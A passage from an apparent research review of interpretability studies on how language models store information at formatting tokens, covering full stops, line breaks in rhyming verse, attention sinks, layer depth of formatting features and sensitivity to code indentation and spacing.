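| Punctuation | 0.7 to 1.4 | 2.9 to 5.1 |
| Articles | 0.6 to 1.5 | −0.1 to 3.4 |
| Function words | 3.0 to 6.5 | 4.0 to 8.6 |
| Punctuation and function words | 4.0 to 7.9 | 4.4 to 9.8 |
| Only what GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 1.6 to 3.1 | 2.8 to 6.1 |

Razzhigaev and colleagues interpret these losses as evidence that models store context in the deleted tokens. The reconstruction scores support this better than the deletions do. Deleting a full stop removes a place where the model could store context, but it also removes the sign that a sentence has ended. On BABILong, a fact without its full stop runs into the irrelevant text around it, which would make the task harder even for a model that stored nothing at punctuation marks. Function words also contribute to the meaning, and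 many standard lists of them include "not". Having GPT-4o choose the deletions reduces this problem, but the shortened text is still unlike most of what the models saw in training.

### Changing the vectors and leaving the text alone

An experimenter can leave the text intact and change only the vectors inside the model. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, did this with GPT-2 Small and two larger models, a DeepSeek and a Gemma. They first trained all three to answer true, false or unknown to questions about short sets of facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?"

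One test sets the vectors of the full stops and question mark to zero in a single layer. If accuracy drops sharply, the model needs those vectors. The opposite test sets every other vector to zero, and if accuracy remains high, the punctuation vectors contain enough information to answer the question.

| Model | Layers where punctuation was both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 5 of 12 |
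| DeepSeek | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma | None |

In three of Gemma's layers, the punctuation vectors were enough for the model to answer, but it could also answer without them, possibly because other tokens also held the same information.

The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence that punctuation stores meaning than it sounds, because much of it comes from the question mark. In each of the last five layers, the question mark alone was both necessary and sufficient. But it is also the last token of the prompt, where a model of this kind normally produces its answer, so the answer has to be there by the last layer whatever symbol the prompt ends with. The full stops provide better evidence. In layer 7, keeping only their vectors was enough for high accuracy, so they must have held the relevant facts, which later layers could then pass to the question mark.

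Zeroing can also mislead because the model never produces a vector of zeros in normal use. Accuracy may fall because later layers can't handle the odd input, even if the original vector contained nothing of interest. In the same study, GPT-2 could answer with only the question mark's vector intact in layer 4, but it failed when the question mark and all the ordinary words were intact and only the full stops were zeroed. Accuracy fell gradually as the words were restored in stages. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens dilute the question mark. Whatever the cause, a result that depends so much on which other vectors are zero is hard to treat as a measure of what one token stores.

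They also ran a patching test, which does not have this weakness. They took the vector at the full stop after "Ben is purple", put it at the full stop after "Dave is nice", and asked the model whether Ben was purple. The second text doesn't mention Ben until the question, so the model can answer correctly only if the vector at the full stop contains the fact. In DeepSeek, about 60% of answers matched the transplanted fact when they swapped the vector in layer 4, compared with about 20% in other layers. GPT-2's share of matching answers also peaked at layer 4, while the swap hardly affected Gemma's answers. They suggest that the difference may come from the length of text each model can handle or from Gemma's training on another model's outputs, but they did not test either explanation.

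At least two of the three models can therefore store a simple fact at the full stop that follows it. The study did not test line breaks. All three models had been trained on this kind of puzzle, so the study does not show that they would do the same without that training.

### The rhyme at the end of the line

In the best-known example of content at a line break, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", the final word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. Jacopin (2026) notes in *Planning or Improvisation?* that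 they tested the effect of position on only one poem. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. Lindsey's group found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

The position test shows that Haiku uses what it stores at the break. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for lines ending in another, and added the difference to one token while the model wrote the next line. Adding it to the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it to the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

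In Gemma 2 9B, the change at the line break also affected words in the middle of the next line. After a line ending in "brick", the model would normally write "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With the rhyme shifted towards "pain", the end became "sun and rain". Maar and colleagues traced much of this effect to two attention heads that attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break. In the four couplets they examined, changing only those two heads' outputs recovered 59% to 93% of the effect.

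Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested what a model stores separately from what it uses. To test storage, they trained probes to predict the second line's rhyme from the vector at the line break. In the largest Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, these probes clearly outperformed probes at the first word of the second line, so the information was concentrated at the end of the first line. To test use, they ran the model on two versions of a first line, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and copied the vector at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run. This patch succeeded if the model's second line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the success rate over five pairs of lines when they patched every layer.

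| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Of 14 models, only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break for information about the rhyme. Patching a single layer had the most effect at the last word of the line up to about layer 30, and at the line break after that. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 move most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. The other models used the rhyme information at the word itself, although it is also present at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models.

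Ma and Rui leave open why the models differ. Gemma has a separate token for the line break, while Qwen and Llama merge it with the comma before it. This is not enough to explain the difference, because the smaller Gemma 3 models also have the separate token, and patching their line breaks did nothing. Size is not enough to explain it either, since Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than Gemma 3 27B.

Two other studies are consistent with this. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters often identify a rhyme ahead of time but seldom plan far ahead. At the line break, Jacopin added features for a chosen word to three models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, then let each model write the whole next line. In Gemma 2 2B, the chosen word nearly always appeared as the first word of the line (703 of 720 lines) rather than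 as the rhyme. One typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", begins with the added word and still ends in the original rhyme.

The features in that experiment may have been the wrong ones, since Jacopin chose them for their effect on the next word. A patching test avoids this problem by copying the line break's entire vector. Jacopin took two poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line and copied the vector from one to the other in every layer. The fourth line took on the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be chance. The vectors at the two line breaks did differ, so the token carries some information about the word before it, but Gemma 2 2B doesn't use that information to choose the rhyme.

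Content stored at a line break may therefore have no effect on the relevant prediction. Attention heads that look back at recent words copy information about them into the next token's vector, whether or not a later layer uses it. The stored content does affect the prediction in Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Haiku's case is the closest to meaning because its features represent particular words, while the experiments on open models change the rhyme, which is a matter of sound.

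### Attention sinks and very large activations

Formatting tokens often receive a lot of attention for a reason that has little to do with content. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend to something. Many heads then attend to an attention sink, a token that contributes little to their output and is usually the first one in the text. A related phenomenon is the massive activation, an entry in a token's vector that is far larger than the others.

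In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues found massive activations almost only on first tokens and on delimiters, such as full stops and line breaks. Other work showed that this depends on the model. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports that Llama 2 7B and OLMo use the first delimiter in a text as a second attention sink, while Llama 3.1 8B uses only the special start token. *House of Cards* (2024) likewise found no massive activations on delimiters in Llama 3 8B.

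*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* hypothesizes that a token can serve as a sink only if it is uninformative in almost every context. Delimiters matter in code, and Llama 3.1 trained on about 2.6 trillion tokens of code, compared with at most 0.16 trillion for Llama 2. A model trained on enough code may therefore be unable to treat delimiters as uninformative. Nobody seems to have tested this by varying only the amount of code.

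*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains how a delimiter can come to resemble the first token. The output of an attention head at position $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} W x_j, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} = 1$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, and the matrix $W$ determines what the head copies. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output is always $W x_1$. A full stop or line break that attends almost entirely to itself has $a_{ii} \approx 1$, and its output is close to $W x_i$. In the first layers, $x_i$ is nearly the same for every copy of the token, so the result hardly depends on the rest of the text. It lies along a direction that a later feed-forward network amplifies into a massive activation.

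A head that works in this way copies no content into the delimiter. Only some heads do this, and only at some delimiters, because the blank line in Gemma 2 9B carries the subject of the next paragraph. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) traced the vectors for "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." in models that replace some or all of their ordinary attention with a kind that needs less compute. The largest values appeared mainly on "Summer" and the first full stop, so not every full stop gets values this large.

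Over a whole corpus, the link between delimiters and massive activations is weak. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that boundary tokens receive 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention per occurrence as content words. But in the dimensions where massive activations occur, the median activation size was 0.71 for boundary tokens and 0.73 for content words. Training can also change massive activations without changing attention much. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that adding a gate, which controls how much a head contributes, halved the largest activation values but left attention to the sink about the same.

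Heavy attention to a line break is weak evidence that the line break stores anything. Attention weights alone don't show whether a head is copying a stored rhyme or using the line break as a sink, a token that heads attend to when they have nothing useful to copy. Sinks also complicate ablation. If an experimenter deletes a full stop or zeroes its vector, heads that used it as a sink have to put their attention elsewhere and may copy unwanted information. Accuracy could then fall even if the full stop stored no content. Patching in a vector from a similar text is safer, since the new vector should work equally well as a sink.

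Massive activations can also hide content from a simple comparison of vectors. Suppose that two line breaks share one entry of 1,000, and that the rest of each vector has length 50 and points in an unrelated direction. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{1000^2}{1000^2 + 50^2} \approx 0.998$$

The two vectors look almost identical, although everything apart from the shared entry is different.

### Can one vector hold both?

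A line break can store content and still have separate formatting features, because a vector can have components along many directions at once. For example, Haiku's line breaks store the width of the line that has just ended, and in a couplet they can also store candidates for the next rhyme. If width and rhyme are stored along nearly perpendicular directions, a later layer can read either one with little interference from the other.

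The experiments do rule out a simpler kind of separation, in which formatting tokens hold only formatting and words hold only content. They also show that formatting can influence where a model puts content, as when the subject of the next paragraph is represented at the blank line before it. Formatting could have this effect even if the model used entirely separate features for formatting and meaning.

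None of these studies measured whether the directions overlap. Copying a line break's whole vector copies everything stored in it. When Ma and Rui replaced the vector after "fright" with the one after "fear", they also replaced any record of the line's length, which is two characters shorter with "fear", but they scored only the rhyme.

A direct test would use verse wrapped at a fixed width, in a model that stores both the width and the rhyme at the line break. The experimenter would change only the width component and check whether the rhyme stayed the same, then change only the rhyme component and check whether the model still broke its lines in the right places. If each change disturbed both predictions, and random changes of the same size did not, that would be evidence against separation. The scoring would have to allow for the fact that a narrower line fits fewer words, so it may call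 for a different rhyme even if the model stores the two separately.

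## In which layers do formatting features appear, and how long do they last?

A model could separate formatting from content by depth as well as by direction, with some layers processing layout and others meaning. Interpretability researchers often describe three stages that would allow this, in which early layers recover the form of the text from its tokens, middle layers work on content, and late layers choose the next token. If formatting features belonged only to the first stage, they should be common in the early layers and disappear before the middle ones.

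Comparing models of different sizes requires relative depth, a layer's number divided by the model's layer count. Layer 5 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B has a relative depth of 5/32, or 16%. Numbering starts at 0, so the first layer is at 0% and the last is just below 100%.

### Perception or detokenization?

Researchers often call the first stage detokenization, because one of its jobs is to join parts of words back into words. Gurnee and colleagues prefer to call it perception, by analogy with the early layers of vision models. Perception is the better name for formatting, because the model has to measure the number of characters since the last line break, which isn't a property of any word and so can't be recovered by joining word parts.

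The name does not imply that perception is separate from content. In layer 0 of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers found features that respond to short, medium or long tokens, but none of them fires on certain common tokens. They suspect that the length of such a token is partly absorbed into a feature that fires only on that token. If so, that feature represents both the token's identity and its length, and removing it would disturb both.

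### Matching features to tokens

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared features at different depths using only the weights of the model and the autoencoder. In the autoencoders they studied, each feature has two directions. The autoencoder uses $r_k$ to read the feature's activity from the residual stream and $f_k$ to write the feature back. Liu and Deng compared these with each token's row in the embedding table, $e_t$, and its column in the output (unembedding) matrix, $u_t$:

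$$\text{input}_k(t) = r_k \cdot e_t, \qquad \text{output}_k(t) = \mathrm{norm}(f_k) \cdot u_t$$

Here, norm is the rescaling that the model applies before the output matrix. A high input score means that token $t$ tends to activate the feature, and a high output score means that the feature raises the logit of $t$, as it does for the promoted tokens on Neuronpedia.

Liu and Deng count a feature as "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. For output scores, they set the threshold for each criterion at the median for the layer two thirds of the way through the model. Llama 3 70B judged samples of features from their top five tokens, without seeing the labels, and mostly agreed with the classification (Cohen's $\kappa$ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

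"Semantic" therefore means coherent at the level of tokens, not necessarily related in meaning. In Gemma 2 9B, one semantic feature promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", while another promotes `Ex`, `ex`, `EX` and `exc`, which are related only by spelling.

A formatting feature could also qualify. The spelling measure for two tokens is 1 minus the number of edits that turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer token. For runs of $m$ and $n$ spaces, with $m < n$, this is

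$$1 - \frac{n - m}{n} = \frac{m}{n}$$

If a feature's top ten tokens were runs of one to ten spaces, its average score over all pairs would be exactly 0.5. The eight semantic features that Liu and Deng print as examples score lower, from 0.29 to 0.47. The space feature would still have to pass the other two tests. A feature for the character count would probably fail, because tokens that occur 60 characters into a line have little else in common.

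The classification therefore does not separate formatting from content. A more relevant measure here would have been the share of a feature's top tokens that begin with whitespace. Liu and Deng considered it among 23 measures but did not include it in the final three.

### A U-shaped curve and what lies under it

Judged by output score, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B are semantic, averaged over layers. The share is high in the first layers, falls towards the middle and rises again near the end.

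Llama 3.1 8B has no such curve. Its share of semantic features, measured by output score, starts near zero and rises to over 50% in the last layer. Measured by input score, the share starts very high and becomes negligible about a third of the way through the model. The two shares cross at layer 11, where both are below 1%.

Liu and Deng attribute the difference to the models' matrices. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and output, so a feature that recognises a token can look the same as one that predicts it. In their account, the left side of the U consists mainly of features that recognise tokens and the right side of features that predict them. Llama has separate matrices, so the scores can distinguish the two roles. This explanation fits the first and last of the three stages well.

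However, the dictionaries also differ. Gemma's come from the Gemma Scope collection and Llama's from Llama Scope, which used a different training method. A feature's reading and writing directions are much closer together in Gemma's dictionaries, which would make the two scores agree more even if the model had separate matrices. Comparing dictionaries from both methods on one model would help tell these explanations apart.

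An intervention supports the output scores. Liu and Deng set a feature's activity to zero on the text where it was strongest and measured the change in the logit of its top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 for non-semantic features whose directions had about the same length. The input scores have no equivalent test, because setting a feature to zero removes its output but does not show which tokens activate it, so the evidence for the early half of Llama's pattern comes only from the weights.

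Features in the middle layers still have effects despite the dip in the U, and formatting may still be present there. Liu and Deng also measured how features affect the queries and keys of the next layer's attention heads, and found the largest effects in the middle layers. They identified features that concentrate a head's attention on a few targets. In every layer they tested, removing one of these features changed the head's attention at least 43 times as much, by the median, as removing a comparable feature without this role. Haiku's character-count features probably have a similar role, since its boundary heads use the count as a query. These are formatting features that a search for coherent groups of tokens would miss.

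### Features for a single token

The simplest features fire on one word and its variants, such as "triangle", "Triangle" and "triangles". Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for them among 3.9 million features from six models. In GPT-2 Small, they found 364, of which 331 (91%) were in layer 0. They say this supports the idea that the first layer represents which token is present, before later layers add information from other positions.

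Single-token features seem to be spread more evenly across layers in the Gemma models. No layer of Gemma 2 2B had more than 6% of the model's single-token features. But these counts come from a different detection method, which considers only the 1% of features in each layer that match one token most distinctively. Each layer has 16,384 features, so the method can select at most 164 per layer. The counts for the first twelve layers were between 82 and 157, so the even spread is partly a result of the method.

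Cho and colleagues tested whether features last by comparing the directions of all features in neighbouring layers, counting a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 as a close match. In GPT-2, 86.8% of the features in layer 0 had no close match in layer 1. The figure fell to 16.0% between layers 1 and 2, and 60% to 70% of features persisted at later steps. Gemma 2 2B also changed most at the start, with 82.8% of features unmatched at the first step, 51.9% at the second and under 5% later.

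Each layer has its own autoencoder, and two autoencoders can divide up the same information differently, which could produce some false mismatches. But this affects every pair of layers, so it can't easily explain why the first step is so much worse. The model may still keep the information across the break, because a later layer can represent the same property along a new direction.

Single-token features persist from the first layer to the second better than other features do. In GPT-2, their similarity across layers 0 and 1 was 10.7 standard deviations above that of random pairs, compared with 4.0 for other features. Features that match strongly across layers also tend to have similar labels. For example, a feature in layer 5 and its match in layer 6 both have labels about the name "Cruz".

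A feature that fires on every line-break token would be the closest formatting equivalent. It might also appear in layer 0, change direction by layer 1 and then last, but the study does not test this. Its main definition requires a complete word, and its causal experiments exclude features whose target is whitespace.

### What depends on a single-token feature?

In the causal experiments, Cho and colleagues subtracted a feature's contribution from the residual stream wherever the feature was active, then measured the logit of its token. They tested seven combinations of a model and a set of dictionaries. In 178 of the 208 total layers, the logit fell significantly more than it did for control features of similar activity.

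The effect was usually larger in later layers. For Gemma 2 2B with the Gemma Scope dictionaries, the average change in the logit was −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last quarter. If the other logits stay the same, these changes lower the token's odds by about 2% and 23%. Removing early features disturbed the layers that followed more than removing late ones did. Across the Gemma models, the total disturbance was 4 to 16 times as large for early features.

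The measure favours late features because it concerns the model's prediction of the next token at the position where the feature fires. An early feature that recognises "Parks" fires on that word, so the experiment measures whether the model becomes less likely to write "Parks" again. The measure is much more relevant to a late feature that predicts "Parks", which fires just before the word. An early line-break feature would have the same disadvantage as the early "Parks" feature. Its main use might be to restart the character count, but the experiment would only show whether it makes a second line break more likely.

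The results also depend on the dictionary. Cho and colleagues removed features and checked whether each feature's token kept roughly the same rank in a readout from the same layer. If it did, that suggests other features carry the same information. The token kept its rank for 62% to 71% of features in the Gemma 2 models, but for 96% to 98% in the two models with Llama Scope dictionaries. Differences between the models may explain some of this gap, but even on the same Gemma models, features for the same token had different effects on later layers depending on which of two sets of dictionaries they came from. A feature that seems indispensable in one dictionary may therefore have substitutes in another, so a study of how long formatting features last should use more than one dictionary.

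### Line length as something the model can name

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes a similar sequence of stages and includes an experiment on line length. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a vector in layer $\ell$ disposes the model to produce, either immediately or later:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \text{ for } t' \geq t$$

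Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at token $t$ in layer $\ell$, and the average covers positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying a vector by $J_\ell$ and then by the output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

In roughly the first third of the model, the lens's highest-scoring tokens make little sense. After that, they name concepts the model is using, including some that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, they become predictions of the next token. The early layers may still contain information that the lens misses, because it only detects what a single token can name. For example, it could easily miss a character count stored as a position on a curve.

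In the line-length experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. At the line break after a 40-character line, the early readouts included "lines" and "length". In intermediate layers, "forty" appeared, along with nearby values such as 39, 41 and 43. Without an instruction to count, the correct number almost never appeared.

A measurement of layout can therefore reach the middle layers as a concept the model can put into words, but apparently only when the task calls for it. The paper describes the same pattern for grammar. When Sonnet continued a story set in the past, it used the right tense, but "past" appeared in the readouts only when Sonnet was asked when the events took place. If line breaking works the same way, a model can use the length of a line without representing the number as a word.

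### The studies on one scale

The table gives one figure for each study, ordered by relative depth.

| Study | Model | Layer | Relative depth | What the figure marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 0 of 12 | 0% | Layer with 91% of the single-token features |
| T-Tech | Llama 3.1 8B | 5 of 32 | 16% | Layer where a linear probe reads the character count best |
| Dunefsky and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 18 of 80 | 23% | Heads that compare a length with a target |
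| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not public | About 33% | Features for the room left on a line |
| *Verbalizable Representations* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not public | About 33% | Point after which the readouts make sense |
| Liu and Deng | Llama 3.1 8B | 11 of 32 | 34% | Crossover from recognising tokens to predicting them |
| Sun and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 26 | 38% | Layer before which sentence and paragraph position features are common |
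| Ma and Rui | Gemma 3 27B | 30 of 62 | 48% | Later of the two layers whose heads move the rhyme to the line break |
| Pochinkov and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 25 to 35 of 42 | 60% to 83% | Layers at a blank line with the most influence on the next paragraph's subject |

The rows about layout come before those about rhyme and subject, as the proposed sequence predicts. But the figures come from different models and mark different things, including a peak, a crossover and an upper limit. A comparison within one model, Gemma 2 2B, is stronger evidence. Its features for position in a sentence or paragraph are common before layer 10, while the pairs of features that Sun and colleagues used to study changes of subject are in layers 12 and 13.

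### Why does Haiku count so early?

A linear probe can read Haiku's character count almost perfectly after layer 1, the second layer. In the seven open models T-Tech studied, the best layer ranged from 3 to 18, or about 14% to 53% of the model's depth.

The results differ partly because the two groups reported different things. Gurnee and colleagues give the probe's accuracy after layer 1 but do not say that it is highest there, and they found that Haiku's representation of the count became sharper with each layer from 0 to 3. T-Tech reports the layer with the highest accuracy, which can come well after the count first becomes readable.

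This explanation is incomplete, because even the best open model reached an $R^2$ of only 0.868, well below Haiku's after layer 1. Differences between the texts are unlikely to account for the gap. Haiku's texts had lines of many widths, most of them shorter than T-Tech's 150 characters, so the counts varied less, which would lower Haiku's $R^2$ for the same typical error. Haiku may have more heads that specialise in counting, and a model with fewer might need several more layers to get a precise count.

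T-Tech's single line width may also have moved the peaks to later layers, because a probe can calculate the count from the space left on the line when every line has the same width. In Haiku, features for the space left appear later than the count does, and similar features in an open model could improve the probe's accuracy in the middle layers. If this explanation is right, the peaks should move to earlier layers when the text has lines of several widths.

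Relative depth can also mislead here. If counting takes a fixed number of steps, two layers might be enough in both a small model and a large one, but they would be a smaller share of the large model's layers. The relative depth of Haiku's layer 1 is unknown because Anthropic does not publish how many layers the model has.

### Formatting after the early layers

Some information about position lasts through the whole model. In Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found features at every depth that track a token's distance from the start of the input. These are not strictly formatting features, because they track the number of tokens regardless of layout.

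The features for position in a sentence or paragraph become less common after layer 10. The model may no longer need them, or later features may combine position with content. A combined feature might correlate too weakly with position for Sun and colleagues to count it, even though the information was still there. Probing each layer for paragraph position would show whether the information itself disappears.

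Formatting has to affect the layers near the output in the case of line breaks, because a line break is a token that the model must predict like any other. Haiku still represents the room left on a line at about 90% of its depth, because it must compute the next word before it can determine whether to break the line. Information about layout can therefore persist into much later layers than the early features that first represent it.

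## Do models read program structure from indentation or from syntax?

Programs allow a cleaner test than prose of whether models separate formatting from meaning, because the rules of a programming language determine which whitespace matters. In Java, C++ and C#, curly braces mark where a block of code begins and ends, so programmers can indent the lines in almost any way. In Python, indentation determines which block a line belongs to.

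Suppose a shop sells two items, priced at 3 and 2, and charges 1 for packing. This Python program prints 7:

```python
total = 0
for price in [3, 2]:
    total += price
    total += 1
print(total)
```

The packing charge is inside the loop, so the program adds it once for each item. Moving `total += 1` four spaces to the left takes it out of the loop, and the program prints 6. In GPT-4's tokenization, this edit deletes a three-space token and changes `␣total` to `total`.

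The Java version prints 6, even though the indent suggests that the packing charge belongs to the loop:

```java
int total = 0;
for (int price : new int[]{3, 2}) {
    total += price;
}
    total += 1;
System.out.println(total);
```

Moving `total += 1;` four spaces to the left doesn't change what the program does. The programmer would have to put that line before the closing brace to charge for packing twice.

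In most published Java code, braces and indents agree, so a model could predict the code well by relying on either one. To find out which cue a model uses, an experimenter has to remove one or make them conflict. Most of the evidence so far comes from the simpler approach of changing a program's layout and checking whether models can still work with it.

### Programs without formatting

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, removed all the formatting they could from programs without changing the syntax tree, the structure that shows how a program's parts nest. In Java, C++ and C#, they removed indents, optional spaces and all but the few line breaks the language needs. The loop above would become `for(int price:new int[]{3,2}){total+=price;}`. In Python, they removed only optional spaces within lines, such as those around `+=`, and left the indents and line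 breaks.

Ten models then had to fill in a missing middle section in each program. The 314 to 355 problems per language came from McEval, a benchmark that tests whether the completed program works. The table gives averages over the ten models.

| Language | Input tokens saved | Problems solved, formatted | Problems solved, unformatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 34.9% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| C++ | 31.1% | 54.6% | 55.0% |
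| C# | 25.3% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Python | 6.5% | 61.2% | 61.6% |

The largest loss was 4.2 percentage points, or about 13 of 314 problems, for Phi-3.5 on C++. None of the losses was statistically significant, but a few of the gains were, such as Qwen2.5's rise from 39.2% to 46.8% on C++. Pan and colleagues suggest that formatting sometimes distracts a model from the logic of a program, but they did not test this.

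These models evidently don't need indentation to complete programs in Java, C++ or C#. This suggests that they can find the blocks from the braces, although the task doesn't always require it. Each prompt described the problem in detail, so a model could sometimes fill the gap from the description and the surrounding names without working out the exact nesting. The Python programs kept their indents, so the Python result doesn't measure the effect of removing them.

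Even after reading unformatted input, the models wrote code that was on average only 2.5% shorter, in tokens, than the same code formatted to a style guide. A model that indents its code after reading a program without indents must get the depth from something else, most likely the braces. But a token count does not show whether each indent had the right depth.

Fine-tuning on 50 unformatted Java programs was enough to teach Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o to write code without formatting. Gemini 1.5 then wrote 35.9% fewer output tokens and GPT-4o 24.8% fewer, with no significant change in how many problems they solved. At least in their behaviour, these models can separate a program from its formatting. Asking for unformatted code in the prompt worked for GPT-4o but not for Gemini 1.5, which often left out elements that the syntax requires and whose success rate on C++ fell from 67.2% to 11.1%.

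### Removing only the indents

Pan and colleagues also tested three of the models with one kind of formatting removed at a time. The table shows the results averaged over C++, C# and Java.

| Model | Fully formatted | No indents | No optional spaces within lines | No formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 77.2% | 76.4% | 76.3% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 71.3% | 67.6% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 68.5% | 68.8% | 68.3% |

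Claude and GPT-4o did about equally well in every condition. Gemini got worse when only the indents were missing, with the largest drop on C#, from 77.4% to 71.1%. Its C# score recovered to 76.4% when the other formatting was missing too. This suggests that the drop didn't happen because Gemini needs indents to find the blocks, since removing more formatting can't restore the information that was in the indents.

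However, a program with line breaks but no indents may be more misleading than one with neither. Every line begins at the left margin, as if it were outside all blocks, while a program on a single line gives no such false cue. Gemini's even lower score without optional spaces within lines counts against this explanation, because those spaces have nothing to do with nesting. Pan and colleagues suggest that partly formatted code is rare in training data, which would explain both drops in score.

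### Adding spaces within lines

Li, Deng and Nie (2025), in *TOKDRIFT*, rewrote Java and Python programs in ways that change their tokens but not what they do. Eighteen of their rules add optional spaces next to operators, brackets and other punctuation. Another six change the style of names, for example from `sortedLst` to `sorted_lst`. The spacing rules don't change indentation, so they test whether models ignore optional whitespace, not how they identify code blocks.

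In one example, adding a space after the dot in `.factorial` changes the tokens from `.factor` and `ial` to `.` and `␣factorial`. The model translated the program into another language incorrectly without the space and correctly with it.

The researchers tested nine models on fixing bugs, translating between Java and Python, and describing a program well enough to write it again from the description. For each rule, they measured sensitivity:

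$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{programs whose result flips between correct and incorrect}}{\text{programs that the rule changes}}$$

On average, sensitivity was 8.29% for spacing and 9.26% for naming. The next table lists the models in each family from smallest to largest.

| Model family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Spacing | Naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3, 8, 70 | 10.22%, 10.99%, 8.51% | 11.48%, 10.68%, 9.43% |
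| Qwen2.5-Coder | 1.5, 7, 32 | 7.07%, 8.87%, 5.71% | 7.73%, 7.95%, 8.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3, 6.7, 33 | 8.36%, 8.71%, 6.26% | 9.88%, 8.95%, 8.95% |

The largest model in each family was the least sensitive to spacing, and its advantage over the smaller ones was statistically significant. For naming, none of the differences between sizes was significant. Larger models therefore seem better at ignoring optional spaces, but not clearly better at ignoring naming style. This would make sense if they treated spacing as irrelevant to the program and names as part of its content.

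Overall accuracy changed less than individual answers did, because flips in opposite directions partly cancel out. Averaged over the nine models, a rule's effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.90 percentage points to a gain of 0.32. Individual models could lose much more, as when adding spaces after all operators in Java lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 43.15% to 34.88%.

A flip does not show that the model misread the program. If a model can only just solve a problem, almost any edit to the prompt might change the result. A useful baseline would be how often results flip after an irrelevant edit elsewhere, such as a small change to the instructions.

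Some of the effect of spacing also comes from how the tokenizer splits names, which an added space can change, as it does with `factorial`. For Llama 3 70B, spacing changes flipped 11.89% of results when they changed how at least one name was split and 7.24% when they did not. The figures were 7.37% and 5.09% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, and 7.12% and 5.80% for DeepSeek-Coder 33B. Most of the sensitivity to spacing therefore remains when the tokenizer splits the names the same way.

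Rarity may explain some of the remaining effect. On GitHub, `( )` is about a thousandth as common as `()`, and adding the space inside the parentheses was one of the most disruptive changes. An unusual string can be hard for a model even if the model represents the program's structure correctly.

### Do the two versions look alike inside the model?

To find where the effect arises, Li and colleagues compared the vectors inside Qwen2.5-Coder 32B before and after each rewrite. They measured the cosine similarity between the two versions' vectors for the last token of each changed stretch, in every layer.

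For both spacing and naming rewrites, the similarity was almost zero at the input, rose in the middle layers and fell again at the last layer. This pattern fits the three stages described earlier. But the similarity stayed low in the middle layers for two of the spacing rules, one that turns `()` into `( )` and one that puts a space between a closing bracket and a full stop. Li and colleagues conclude that the model treats the original and rewritten code in these cases as different in meaning.

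High similarity in the middle layers may not reflect shared meaning, because massive activations can also inflate it, so the comparison needs a baseline from pairs of unrelated tokens. Low similarity is also ambiguous, because the rewrite often changes which token comes last. In the `factorial` example, the comparison is between the vectors for `ial` and `␣factorial`.

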